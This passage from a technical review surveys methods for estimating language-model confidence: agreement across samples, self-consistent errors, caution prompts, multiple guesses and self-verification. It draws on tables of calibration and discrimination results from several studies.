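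Agreement rates from small samples are also noisy. If the model gives its most common answer with probability $p$, the agreement rate over $m$ samples has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. For $p = 0.6$, that is 22 percentage points with five samples and 8 with 40. A model that gives the same answer 80% of the time will give it in all of four samples about 41% of the time ($0.8^4$), so unanimity in a small sample does not show that the model would nearly always give that answer.

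Merdjanovska and colleagues at Amazon examined how these ties affect a common way of comparing confidence scores. The user rejects the least confident answers, and a curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. A larger area under the curve means a better score. With many ties, the curve has only a few real points, and researchers have often joined them with straight lines. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the user has rejected every answer. A straight line from the last real point to that end adds area as if the score could distinguish among unanimous answers, which it can't.

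When the researchers replaced the straight lines with steps, the area for the agreement rate fell from 0.808 to 0.683 on Qwen3-32B, moving it from first of five methods to last. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it dropped from first of four to last. The agreement rate was also weak on other measures. The table gives averages over four tasks in which the model classified film reviews, product searches or questions posted online. Token counts include input and output and are relative to asking for the label alone.

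| Model | Score | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | One stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7× |
| Qwen3-32B | Agreement of four | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0× |
| Qwen3-32B | Plain average of four stated confidences | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One stated confidence | 0.691 | 0.184 | 1.9× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Agreement of four | 0.579 | 0.266 | 4.0× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Plain average of four stated confidences | 0.705 | 0.187 | 7.4× |

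On these tasks, agreement was worse than a single stated confidence in both calibration and discrimination, the reverse of what Lyu and colleagues found on reasoning problems. As the five-answer example suggests, the plain average left the calibration error unchanged but broke many of the ties, and so ranked the answers slightly better. With the models' reasoning modes turned on, the agreement rate's AUROC was 0.622 for Qwen and 0.569 for Claude, still below that of the stated confidence. Agreement probably did worse because a model that reads a film review differently from the person who labelled it will read it the same way every time.

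### When every sample repeats the same mistake

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines this failure exactly. The model answers a question once by taking the most probable token at each step, then gives 15 sampled answers. The paper counts the first answer as a self-consistent error if it is wrong and all 15 samples mean the same thing.

No measure of agreement can catch such errors, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Each of them has an agreement rate of 100%, so a right answer can tie with it but never beat it. If a share $s$ of the right answers is also unanimous, then for these errors

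$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}s \le 0.5 ,$$

which is no better than guessing. The measured values are close to this. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites the results: a score based on how widely the meanings of the samples spread had an AUROC of 0.461 on self-consistent errors and 0.882 on the rest. Such errors were as common in larger models as in smaller ones, or more so.

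How often they occur matters more to a user. The largest audit is Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, in which 53 members of a graduate computer science course drew 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The table shows the GPQA results. The last row comes from a slightly different selection of questions.

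| Model and prompt | Majority answer wrong | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, not told to reason | 52% | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, not told to reason | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason | 42% | 59% | 28% |

Filtering GPT-4.1's answers for high agreement barely helped, reducing the error rate from 52% to 48%. The smaller model's repeated answers agreed less often, and agreement was a better sign of correctness. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59), where many different wrong answers are possible, than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38).

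The course members wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact version of each model. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with a fixed prompt and a recorded version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Mean agreement was again 89%, and the majority answer was right 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an older model that does not reason at length unless asked, so this accuracy should not be assumed to hold for current models. However, in a smaller, exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Ding found the same excessive agreement in the strongest model.

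Some of the agreement was unrelated to the content of the questions. Althoubi cites Ding's finding that majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the order of the options was shuffled. A model that favours a particular letter will repeat its answer for that reason alone. Shuffling the options between samples is an easy precaution, because it makes such a model's answers differ. It doesn't help with a false belief, because the model will choose the same wrong answer whichever letter it appears under. Agreement with a second model isn't fully independent evidence either, since the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than their individual answer tendencies would predict.

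The problem also appears, on a smaller scale, with plain factual questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model answered trivia questions and then gave three more samples. All three samples repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The mistakes included an incorrect claim about a boxer and a wrong origin for the ambulance. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, while the models' stated confidence in the same answers reached 0.920 and 0.959. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, but like the Amazon results, they suggest that for short answers, recent models' stated confidence can be a better signal of correctness than agreement.

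### Reasoning models make fewer mistakes but repeat them more

Comparing reasoning models with other models cannot show what reasoning does to agreement, because the models also differ in size and training. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model from 2025 whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its parameters. He took eight samples per question, from an 8-billion and a 32-billion parameter version, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, that chance is

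$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)} .$$

For example, suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, and four of those have the answer 9 and two have the answer 12. Then $C = (4 \times 3 + 2 \times 1)/(6 \times 5) = 0.47$. If all six had the answer 9, $C$ would be 1. The table gives the averages for the larger version.

| Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 0.297 | 0.487 |
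| AIME (open answers) | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (open answers) | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The smaller version moved in the same direction on all five sets, so all ten differences are in the same direction, though many are individually uncertain, especially on AMC, where few questions produced enough errors to compare. Reasoning also changes which questions a model gets wrong, and those it still gets wrong might be only the ones with a tempting wrong answer. To check whether this explained the increase, Althoubi kept only the questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The typical increase was 0.124 instead of 0.133, so the selection of questions explains little of it.

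Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. This leaves fewer mistakes to catch, but those that remain are more likely to look certain. How many unanimous answers are wrong depends on which effect is larger, and the balance may well differ between school maths and graduate science. Voting over eight samples instead of using one still achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement in accuracy on MATH-500, both in models that reason and in models that don't.

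More samples of the same kind will not correct a repeated mistake, but a different method might. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) compares ways of overturning a vote of 16 samples from open reasoning models on competition maths. The rule is to take eight further responses and change the answer only if enough of them agree on a different one. In an illustrative case from AIME 2026, the majority answer is 9, and eight more rounds of reasoning by the same model do not change it. When the model instead writes eight programs and a computer runs them, seven return 83, which is enough to overturn the vote at a threshold of six. This check is partly external, because the model wrote the programs but did not generate their output as text.

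### Whether stated confidence improves the vote

Weighting votes by confidence can also change which answer wins, since one high-confidence sample may outweigh two low-confidence ones. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested this on nine open models and four sets of reasoning questions. They got a confidence score from the model after each sampled answer, rescaled the scores so that small differences counted for more, and took a weighted vote. P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, worked best as the score. With it, ten samples did as well as 18.6 samples in an ordinary vote, or 46% fewer. With a stated confidence from 0 to 100, the reduction was 30%.

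The best-calibrated of Taubenfeld and colleagues' scores, a plain verdict of 0 or 1 adjusted afterwards, saved only 10%. They explain this with an imaginary model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and gives exactly those figures as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated and separates right from wrong answers very well across the whole set, but it gives every answer to the same question the same confidence, so its scores cannot affect the vote. They therefore measured how often a right answer scores above a wrong answer to the same question. This happened in 62.3% of pairs with P(True) and 56.1% with the 0-to-100 confidence, where guessing would give about 50%.

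Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after correction for multiple comparisons. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and it was right in 56.3% of the cases where they differed. This result is closer to Taubenfeld and colleagues' than it looks. Their 46% reduction in samples corresponds to a relative gain in accuracy of only 1.1%, because accuracy rises so slowly after the first few samples that even a tiny improvement takes many more samples to match. A strict test could easily miss a gain that small. Althoubi's finding about the smaller Qwen3 model is harder to reconcile with routine use of weights, because a high token probability for the answer went with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

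### What the extra calls cost

The cost of sampling grows in proportion to the number of samples, so 40 samples, which allow finer distinctions in confidence, cost about 40 times as much as one answer. They need not take 40 times as long, because they can run at the same time. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples for voting, and Lyu and colleagues found useful confidence scores from as few as 3 to 5.

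Reasoning widens the gap in compute between sampling repeated answers and asking for a stated confidence. After a long chain of reasoning, a model needs only a few more tokens to state a number. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests with reasoning on, asking for a confidence as well as a label took 1.2 or 1.3 times as much compute as asking for the label alone. Four samples still took about four times as much, because the model had to reason afresh each time. Developers can avoid the repeated calls by training a model to state its agreement rate in a single reply, but a model that makes the same mistake in every sample would then learn to state 100% confidence in that mistake.

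## Whether asking for caution does more than lower the numbers

A caution prompt needs the least extra computation of the three defences, because it adds a line to the question and requires no extra samples. Some prompts ask for caution directly, such as "be conservative" or "you will be punished if you are wrong but certain". Others don't mention caution but set a task that tends to lower confidence, such as reasoning step by step, listing several guesses with a probability for each, or rating every step of a solution. Either kind can reduce expected calibration error (ECE) just by lowering every score, as in the ten-answer example, so each result below must also be checked for an improvement in AUROC or the Brier score.

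### Telling a model to be careful

Researchers at first disagreed about whether such wording has any effect. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* reports a small test in which GPT-3.5 answered questions after one of two opening lines, "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT". With the confident line, ECE was 0.274 and AUROC was 0.568. With the cautious line, ECE was 0.281 and AUROC was 0.595. The researchers concluded that giving the model a personality makes little difference.

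In *Calibrating LLM Confidence with Semantic Steering*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that this wording was too mild. In their "very cautious" prompt, they warn the model that it is making important decisions and tell it that it should "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". The table compares the results from this prompt with those from a plain one. The figures seem to come from GPT-3.5 answering without step-by-step reasoning.

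| Questions | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | −14.7 points | −0.093 | −0.006 |
| Business ethics | −20.5 points | −0.173 | +0.116 |
| Professional law | −17.7 points | −0.156 | −0.015 |
| Object counting | −16.9 points | −0.151 | +0.286 |
| Common-sense yes-or-no questions | −16.9 points | −0.132 | +0.016 |
| Working out dates | −25.3 points | −0.267 | +0.001 |
| Grade-school maths | −26.0 points | −0.227 | +0.037 |

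A milder version, without the instruction to give low confidence, lowered the mean by less than two points on every set. Wording can therefore change stated confidence a lot, but here it did so only when the prompt included that instruction. This fits Obadinma and Zhu's claim that models change their confidence substantially only when told to.

On every set, the fall in ECE was within six percentage points of the fall in mean confidence. One would expect this if the prompt mostly shifted an overconfident model's scores down. AUROC hardly changed on five of the seven sets.

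Object counting is the exception. With the plain prompt, AUROC there was only 0.503, and telling the model to be very confident raised its mean confidence by less than a tenth of a point. Almost every answer must already have had a confidence of 100%, so nearly all the scores were tied. The cautious prompt broke many of these ties, and it tended to lower confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. This counts against the strictest form of the imitation view, on which right and wrong answers lose confidence together.

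The gain on business ethics is harder to attribute to caution. The mild prompt raised AUROC by 0.109 there while barely changing the mean confidence. Asking for the confidence before the answer, without mentioning caution, raised AUROC by 0.111.

### Combining prompts of differing caution

Zhou and colleagues do not rely on the cautious prompt alone. They ask each question five times, with prompts that range from very cautious to very confident, and combine the replies. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the five stated confidences, $\sigma$ their standard deviation, and $A$ the share of replies that give the most common answer. The combined confidence is

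$$c = \mu \cdot A \cdot \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu} .$$

Suppose a model is asked to name the largest desert. It answers Antarctica with 60% confidence under the very cautious prompt, and the Sahara with 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% confidence under the other four. Then $\mu$ is 80%, $\sigma$ is 14 points and $A$ is 0.8. The last factor is 0.85, so the combined confidence is $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.85 = 54\%$.

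The method then keeps the answer whose own confidence is closest to the combined confidence. In this example that is Antarctica at 60%, even though $A$ measured agreement on the Sahara. So a user can receive a minority answer with a confidence based partly on agreement about a different answer.

The next table gives averages over the seven sets of questions, with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | ECE, one plain prompt | ECE, five prompts | AUROC, one plain prompt | AUROC, five prompts |
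|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.581 | 0.770 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.298 | 0.127 | 0.562 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4 | 0.107 | 0.072 | 0.655 | 0.811 |

Here discrimination clearly improved along with calibration. But $A$ is an agreement rate over five samples, and agreement alone improves discrimination on reasoning questions. On the five sets where Zhou and colleagues compare their steering method with agreement among five plain samples from GPT-3.5, the steering method's average AUROC was 0.754, against 0.730 for plain agreement. The steering method did better on three of the sets, but plain agreement did better on law and maths (0.927 against 0.856 on maths). The steering method had a larger advantage in ECE, 0.117 against 0.187. The figures for plain agreement are identical to those in the 2023 paper, so the two methods probably ran on different versions of GPT-3.5. Running five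 copies of the plain prompt through the same formula would show how much the differences in caution contribute, but Zhou and colleagues do not report this.

The formula can also overcorrect. Both $A$ and the last factor are at most 1, so the combined score never exceeds the average of the five. On business ethics questions without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was already well calibrated, and the method raised its ECE from 0.051 to 0.099 and lowered its AUROC from 0.841 to 0.776. Llama 3's ECE on the same questions rose from 0.150 to 0.265, and underconfidence is the likely cause of both increases.

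*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a reason why instructions shift the level so easily without improving the ranking. It treats a model's internal signals as directions in its activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The direction that tracks accuracy and the one that controls stated confidence are almost at right angles, so moving along one barely changes the position along the other. When the researchers read the accuracy signal and adjusted the stated number to match it, calibration error was much lower than with Zhou and colleagues' method on every model tested. This supports the readout view, though the technique needs access to the model's internals.

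### Threats and challenges

A user can threaten the model or cast doubt on its answer instead of asking for low numbers. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (Ding, Ni and Bi, 2025) tests both approaches on three vision-language models, which answer questions about images (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and DeepSeek-VL2-16B). The models labelled each answer "certain" or "uncertain" instead of giving a percentage. One prompt threatened punishment for a wrong answer labelled "certain". Another asked the model to explain its answer before labelling it. In the challenge condition, the user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think your answer is right" and asked whether it was still certain.

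The main measure in the study is alignment, the share of answers whose label fits the outcome ("certain" and right, or "uncertain" and wrong). This has a weakness that matters here: if a model is usually wrong, labelling everything "uncertain" gives high alignment. The published shares are enough to calculate AUROC as well. With only two labels, if $h$ is the share of right answers labelled "certain" and $f$ the share of wrong answers labelled "certain", then

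$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + h - f) .$$

The table compares the challenge with a neutral follow-up question for Qwen2.5-VL. The three question sets are Dyn-VQA, which requires multi-step reasoning and outside knowledge; Visual7W, which tests basic image understanding; and MMMU Pro, which has expert-written questions.

| | Dyn-VQA | Visual7W | MMMU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 19% | 48% | 51% |
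| Alignment, neutral question | 0.327 | 0.550 | 0.561 |
| Alignment, challenge | 0.808 | 0.528 | 0.489 |
| Alignment if always "uncertain" | 0.812 | 0.524 | 0.487 |
| AUROC, neutral question | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, challenge | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On Dyn-VQA, the challenge more than doubled alignment, but the model labelled 97% of its answers "uncertain" and did almost exactly as well as a program that always prints that word. On the other two sets, where about half of the answers were right, alignment fell. After the challenge, all three models labelled between 93% and 100% of their answers "uncertain", and LLaVA did so for every answer on every set.

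The threat of punishment had less effect. The table shows AUROC, calculated in the same way, for Qwen2.5-VL when it gave an answer and a label together, with accuracy in brackets.

| Prompt | Dyn-VQA | Visual7W | MMMU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.64 (18%) | 0.61 (44%) | 0.51 (46%) |
| Punishment | 0.64 (17%) | 0.58 (43%) | 0.52 (46%) |
| Explanation | 0.68 (20%) | 0.63 (47%) | 0.57 (53%) |
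| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.73 (21%) | 0.61 (49%) | 0.62 (64%) |

On all three sets, the model said "certain" slightly more often after the threat, the opposite of the intended effect. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak grasp of instructions, and the threat did reduce overconfidence in the 72-billion-parameter version. Explaining and reasoning were more useful here, as the elicitation view predicts for prompts that give the model some work to do. LLaVA did not benefit, because it mostly answered without the requested explanation.

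Text-only models follow instructions better, but a threat can still backfire with them. Given written versions of the Dyn-VQA questions, Qwen2.5 labelled 60% of its right answers "uncertain" under the plain prompt and 91% under the threat, so a system that kept only "certain" answers would have discarded about nine in ten right ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.53. DeepSeek's text model was overconfident under the plain prompt, calling 84% of its answers certain although only 23% were right, and the threat raised its AUROC from 0.54 to 0.62. As with object counting, asking for caution helped when the model gave nearly every answer top confidence under the plain prompt.

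Newer models respond very little to a stated penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, that a right answer earned one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points. A model that is right with probability $c$ should answer only if

$$c - \lambda(1-c) \ge 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} .$$

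When the researchers raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points, the models' stated confidence barely changed. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, at penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence still averaged 89%, with an ECE of 0.499. GPT-5 mini's averaged 67%, far below the 91% threshold for answering at a penalty of 10, but like the other models it answered nearly every question. Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

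The flat confidence is not itself a fault, because the penalty for a mistake does not affect the chance that an answer is right. A higher penalty should change only the decision whether to answer, not the stated probability. If a prompt lowered that probability by raising the stakes, a user who then applied a stricter threshold would be counting the penalty twice.

### Reasoning before stating a confidence

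Step-by-step reasoning is a more promising way to make a model cautious, since working through a problem might reveal where the model is uncertain. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* compares step-by-step reasoning with a plain prompt on GPT-3.5.

| Questions | Accuracy, plain → reasoning | ECE, plain → reasoning | AUROC, plain → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 28% → 80% | 0.660 → 0.101 | 0.650 → 0.548 |
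| Working out dates | 47% → 73% | 0.470 → 0.234 | 0.570 → 0.574 |
| Common-sense yes-or-no questions | 66% → 68% | 0.260 → 0.220 | 0.528 → 0.598 |
| Professional law | 46% → 52% | 0.443 → 0.397 | 0.505 → 0.522 |
| Business ethics | 67% → 61% | 0.234 → 0.300 | 0.552 → 0.560 |
| Average | 51% → 67% | 0.413 → 0.250 | 0.561 → 0.564 |

If a model is overconfident throughout, its mean confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, GPT-3.5's stated confidence averaged about 92% both with and without reasoning. ECE fell with reasoning because accuracy rose while confidence stayed about the same. This helps the user, but it did not come from caution, and the model became no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

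GPT-4 is the extreme case. Reasoning step by step on the maths problems, it was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064. The Brier score would also be 0.064, since each wrong answer scores 1 and each right answer scores 0. Both figures look excellent, but AUROC was 0.5 because every answer had the same stated confidence, which could not have helped a user find the 6.4% of answers that were wrong.

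Tian and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning did not improve the calibration of stated confidence. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tests models on judging whether one variable directly causes another. Step-by-step prompting reduced the ECE of Google's small open model Gemma 4 E4B on three sets of variables but did not consistently improve its AUROC.

### Asking for several guesses

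Listing several guesses lowers confidence partly because the probabilities cannot total more than 100%. If a model lists four guesses and gives at least 5% to each of the other three, its top guess cannot get more than 85%. The important question is whether confidence in the top guess falls more when that guess is wrong.

Tian and colleagues tested this in 2023 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. They calculated the Brier score after recalibration, which raises each probability to a fitted power and rescales the results. This removes much of the difference in overall confidence level, so a prompt cannot improve the score just by lowering every number. They also measured the area under the same kind of accuracy curve that Merdjanovska and colleagues used. Unlike AUROC, this area also increases when the answers are more accurate. The table shows their results on science questions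 (SciQ) for one guess and for four.

| Model | ECE, 1 → 4 guesses | Brier after recalibration, 1 → 4 | Accuracy-curve area, 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.234 → 0.065 | 0.214 → 0.209 | 0.744 → 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.201 → 0.056 | 0.165 → 0.185 | 0.843 → 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.265 → 0.151 | 0.247 → 0.226 | 0.663 → 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.204 → 0.048 | 0.201 → 0.216 | 0.776 → 0.711 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.196 → 0.105 | 0.239 → 0.229 | 0.648 → 0.648 |

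ECE fell sharply for every model. The other two measures changed only a little, and both measures got worse for GPT-4 and Claude 2, the two models with the best starting scores. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, ECE again fell for all five models. The area also fell for all five, but the recalibrated Brier score improved for four. On ordinary trivia, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.024 with one guess to 0.041 with four.

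Recalibration alone reduced the ECE of a single GPT-4 guess on the science questions from 0.201 to 0.084, so it would have provided most of the improvement. However, recalibration requires questions with known answers, which prompting for several guesses does not.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* reports better results for this method. Asking for several guesses was the best prompt overall on GPT-3.5, with an average AUROC of 0.652 compared with 0.561 for the plain prompt, but it greatly reduced accuracy on maths. On GPT-4, showing the model its answer in a new conversation gave the most consistent improvement. No prompt was best on every model and every kind of question, and the prompts generally improved calibration more than discrimination.

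### Multiplying the confidence of each step

Multiplying a model's confidence in each step of its reasoning can make the result look cautious even when confidence in every step is high. Five steps at 95% give $0.95^5 = 77\%$, and the same solution written out in ten steps at 95% each would give 60%. The score thus depends on how finely the model divides its work. The product is the chance that every step is right only if mistakes in different steps are independent. Even then, it may differ from the chance that the answer is right, because a wrong step does not always lead to a wrong answer.

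On GPT-3.5, this method left average ECE almost unchanged compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (0.238 versus 0.244). ECE improved from 0.37 to 0.27 on law but worsened from 0.10 to 0.22 on maths. The model was probably underconfident on maths, since its accuracy was 76% and an overconfident model would have needed products averaging about 98% to reach that ECE. Accuracy also fell by four points on maths and ten on dates.

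Average AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.60, mostly because of the date questions, where it rose from 0.57 to 0.72. One possible reason is that harder problems take more steps, so the product falls further on the questions the model is more likely to get wrong. If so, some of the gain comes from the number of steps rather than from the stated confidences.

### Caution prompts against recalibration

If a prompt mainly shifts the scores up or down, recalibration is the natural alternative. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil et al., 2026) compared prompting with recalibration on questions about medical images, using open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families with 2 to 38 billion parameters. No prompt consistently improved calibration, whether it threatened a penalty, asked for reasoning or split the task into stages, and many made it worse. Asking for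 several guesses helped slightly.

For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions averaged 0.419. The several-guesses prompt reduced it to 0.356, and a standard recalibration rule reduced it to 0.042. The rule was fitted to answers from the same collection of questions, so it might do less well elsewhere. It also could not improve the ranking. Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC on those questions was 0.710 both before and after recalibration.

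Sometimes a prompt has little information to bring out. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) compares methods on medical images, including several guesses and Zhou and colleagues' steering. On a test set where the models were right about 20% of the time, every method had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

None of these studies measures the effect of adding a plain "be careful" to the prompt of a leading commercial model released in 2026. The risk of overcorrection may be greater with these models, because some strong models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, have been underconfident even without such a prompt.

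## Whether a second look at the answer adds information

Self-verification gives the model a specific answer to examine, so it could in principle lower confidence only in wrong answers. The data-processing inequality implies that a check without new evidence can't add to the information the model already has, but the first answer may not have used all of that information.

A second look can take several forms. A user can open a new session, show the model the question and its answer, and ask how likely the answer is to be right. Kadavath and colleagues ask the model to judge whether the answer is true or false, and derive P(True) from that judgment. In ordinary conversation, the user often just asks, "Are you sure?" In a debate, an opponent argues against the model, which then estimates its chance of winning.

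### When a check is worth having

Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that the checker approves, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it approves. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an approved answer is right:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b} .$$

Suppose 70% of answers are right, and the checker approves 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, it approves 665 right ones and 240 wrong ones, so 73% of approved answers are right, three points more than without the check. If it approved only 20% of the wrong answers, it would approve 60 of them, and 92% of approved answers would be right.

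The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{approved})}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{a}{b} .$$

The ratio $a/b$ is 1.19 for the lenient checker and 4.75 for the strict one. A checker that approves 99% of right answers and 99% of wrong ones has a ratio of 1, so its approval adds no information. Repeating a check multiplies the odds by the same ratio each time only if the checks make their mistakes independently. A model that has missed an error once will probably miss it again, so five approvals from the same model are much weaker evidence than approvals from five independent checks.

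Rejections can be more informative than approvals. The lenient checker rejects 95 of the 1,000 answers, and 60 of those are wrong, so a rejected answer is right only 37% of the time. But a user who reviewed only the rejected answers would still miss 240 of the 300 errors.

### Rating an answer in a new session

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* compared five prompts over five kinds of question. The prompt that helped GPT-4 most consistently asked it to rate an answer in a new session.

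With the plain prompt, GPT-4's stated confidence left plenty of room for improvement, averaging an ECE of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.627 across eight sets of questions.

However, the comparison changes both the session and the task. In the new session, the model has to reason about the answer, while under the plain prompt it has to give only an answer and a confidence. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra reasoning, which the model could have done in the original session.

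### Reasoning before stating a confidence

More recent evidence suggests that reasoning can matter a lot. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave 270 questions to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-32B and controlled how much it wrote before answering. If the model stopped early, the software added "Wait," and made it continue, and once it reached the limit, the software cut it off and prompted it for an answer and a confidence.

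They compared this with sampling ten short answers and measuring how much their meanings varied. A reasoning budget of about 200 tokens took roughly as much compute as the ten short answers.

| Questions | Method | Right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 |
| Fact retrieval | Stated confidence, 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
| Fact retrieval | Spread of ten short answers | 47% | 0.89 |
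| Mathematics | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, 200 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Spread of ten short answers | 25% | 0.86 |

On the factual questions, reasoning barely changed DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, but its confidence scores became much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In the earlier tests on GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning had left the average AUROC almost unchanged. DeepSeek-R1 had been trained to reason at length, and it was also prompted to keep re-evaluating its confidence and to try not to overestimate it. The experiment does not separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt.

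With the same parameters and the same question, the model's stated confidence became much more informative after it wrote a few hundred tokens of reasoning. The short replies had evidently left out some usable knowledge. This is relevant to whether a second look adds information, although here the model reasoned before answering instead of reviewing a finished answer.

Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that the model has no usable confidence signal until it writes out the alternatives. As evidence, they gave only the reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and measured how uncertain it was about which answer would follow. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, that uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. But the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they were not the same signal. The AUROC of 0.66 on factual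 questions without reasoning is also above chance. The results show that reasoning makes more information available, but they don't show that the model had none before it reasoned.

### Why a model approves rival answers

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that P(True) tracked correctness in sufficiently large models. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested a close variant on newer models, using the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" when a model judges its own answer. This variant was overconfident on every model in their main tables. They propose an explanation they call suggestibility, in which a model that knows little about a topic is more likely to accept a claim just because it appears in the prompt. For example, a model that knows nothing about a person named Kang Ji-hwan may give 60% to the claim that he was born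 in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

A test of this idea used Qwen3-8B and 1,000 trivia questions. For each question, the model generated ten candidate answers and judged each one separately. The probabilities it assigns to incompatible answers should add up to no more than 100%. After a correction for overlapping answers, the totals tended to be higher on questions the model had answered wrongly. High confidence in competing answers is therefore a sign that the model's answer may be wrong.

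The remedy is to divide the confidence in the chosen answer by the total. Suppose a model, asked in separate prompts about the largest desert, gives 90% to the Sahara, 80% to Antarctica and 70% to the Gobi. The adjusted confidence in the Sahara is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.8+0.7} = 37.5\% .$$

If the model had given each rival only 5%, the total would have been 100% and the Sahara would have kept its 90%. Two answers that both started at 90% can therefore end up far apart, which wouldn't happen if a caution prompt lowered every score equally. Each candidate must be rated in a separate prompt, because if one prompt lists them all, the model can adjust the probabilities to add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency.

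The full formula has to deal with rivals that overlap. Let $f(c)$ be the confidence in claim $c$, $c_0$ the chosen answer, and $C$ the set of rivals. Then

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c \in C} f(c)\,u(c)\,d(c)\Bigr) .$$

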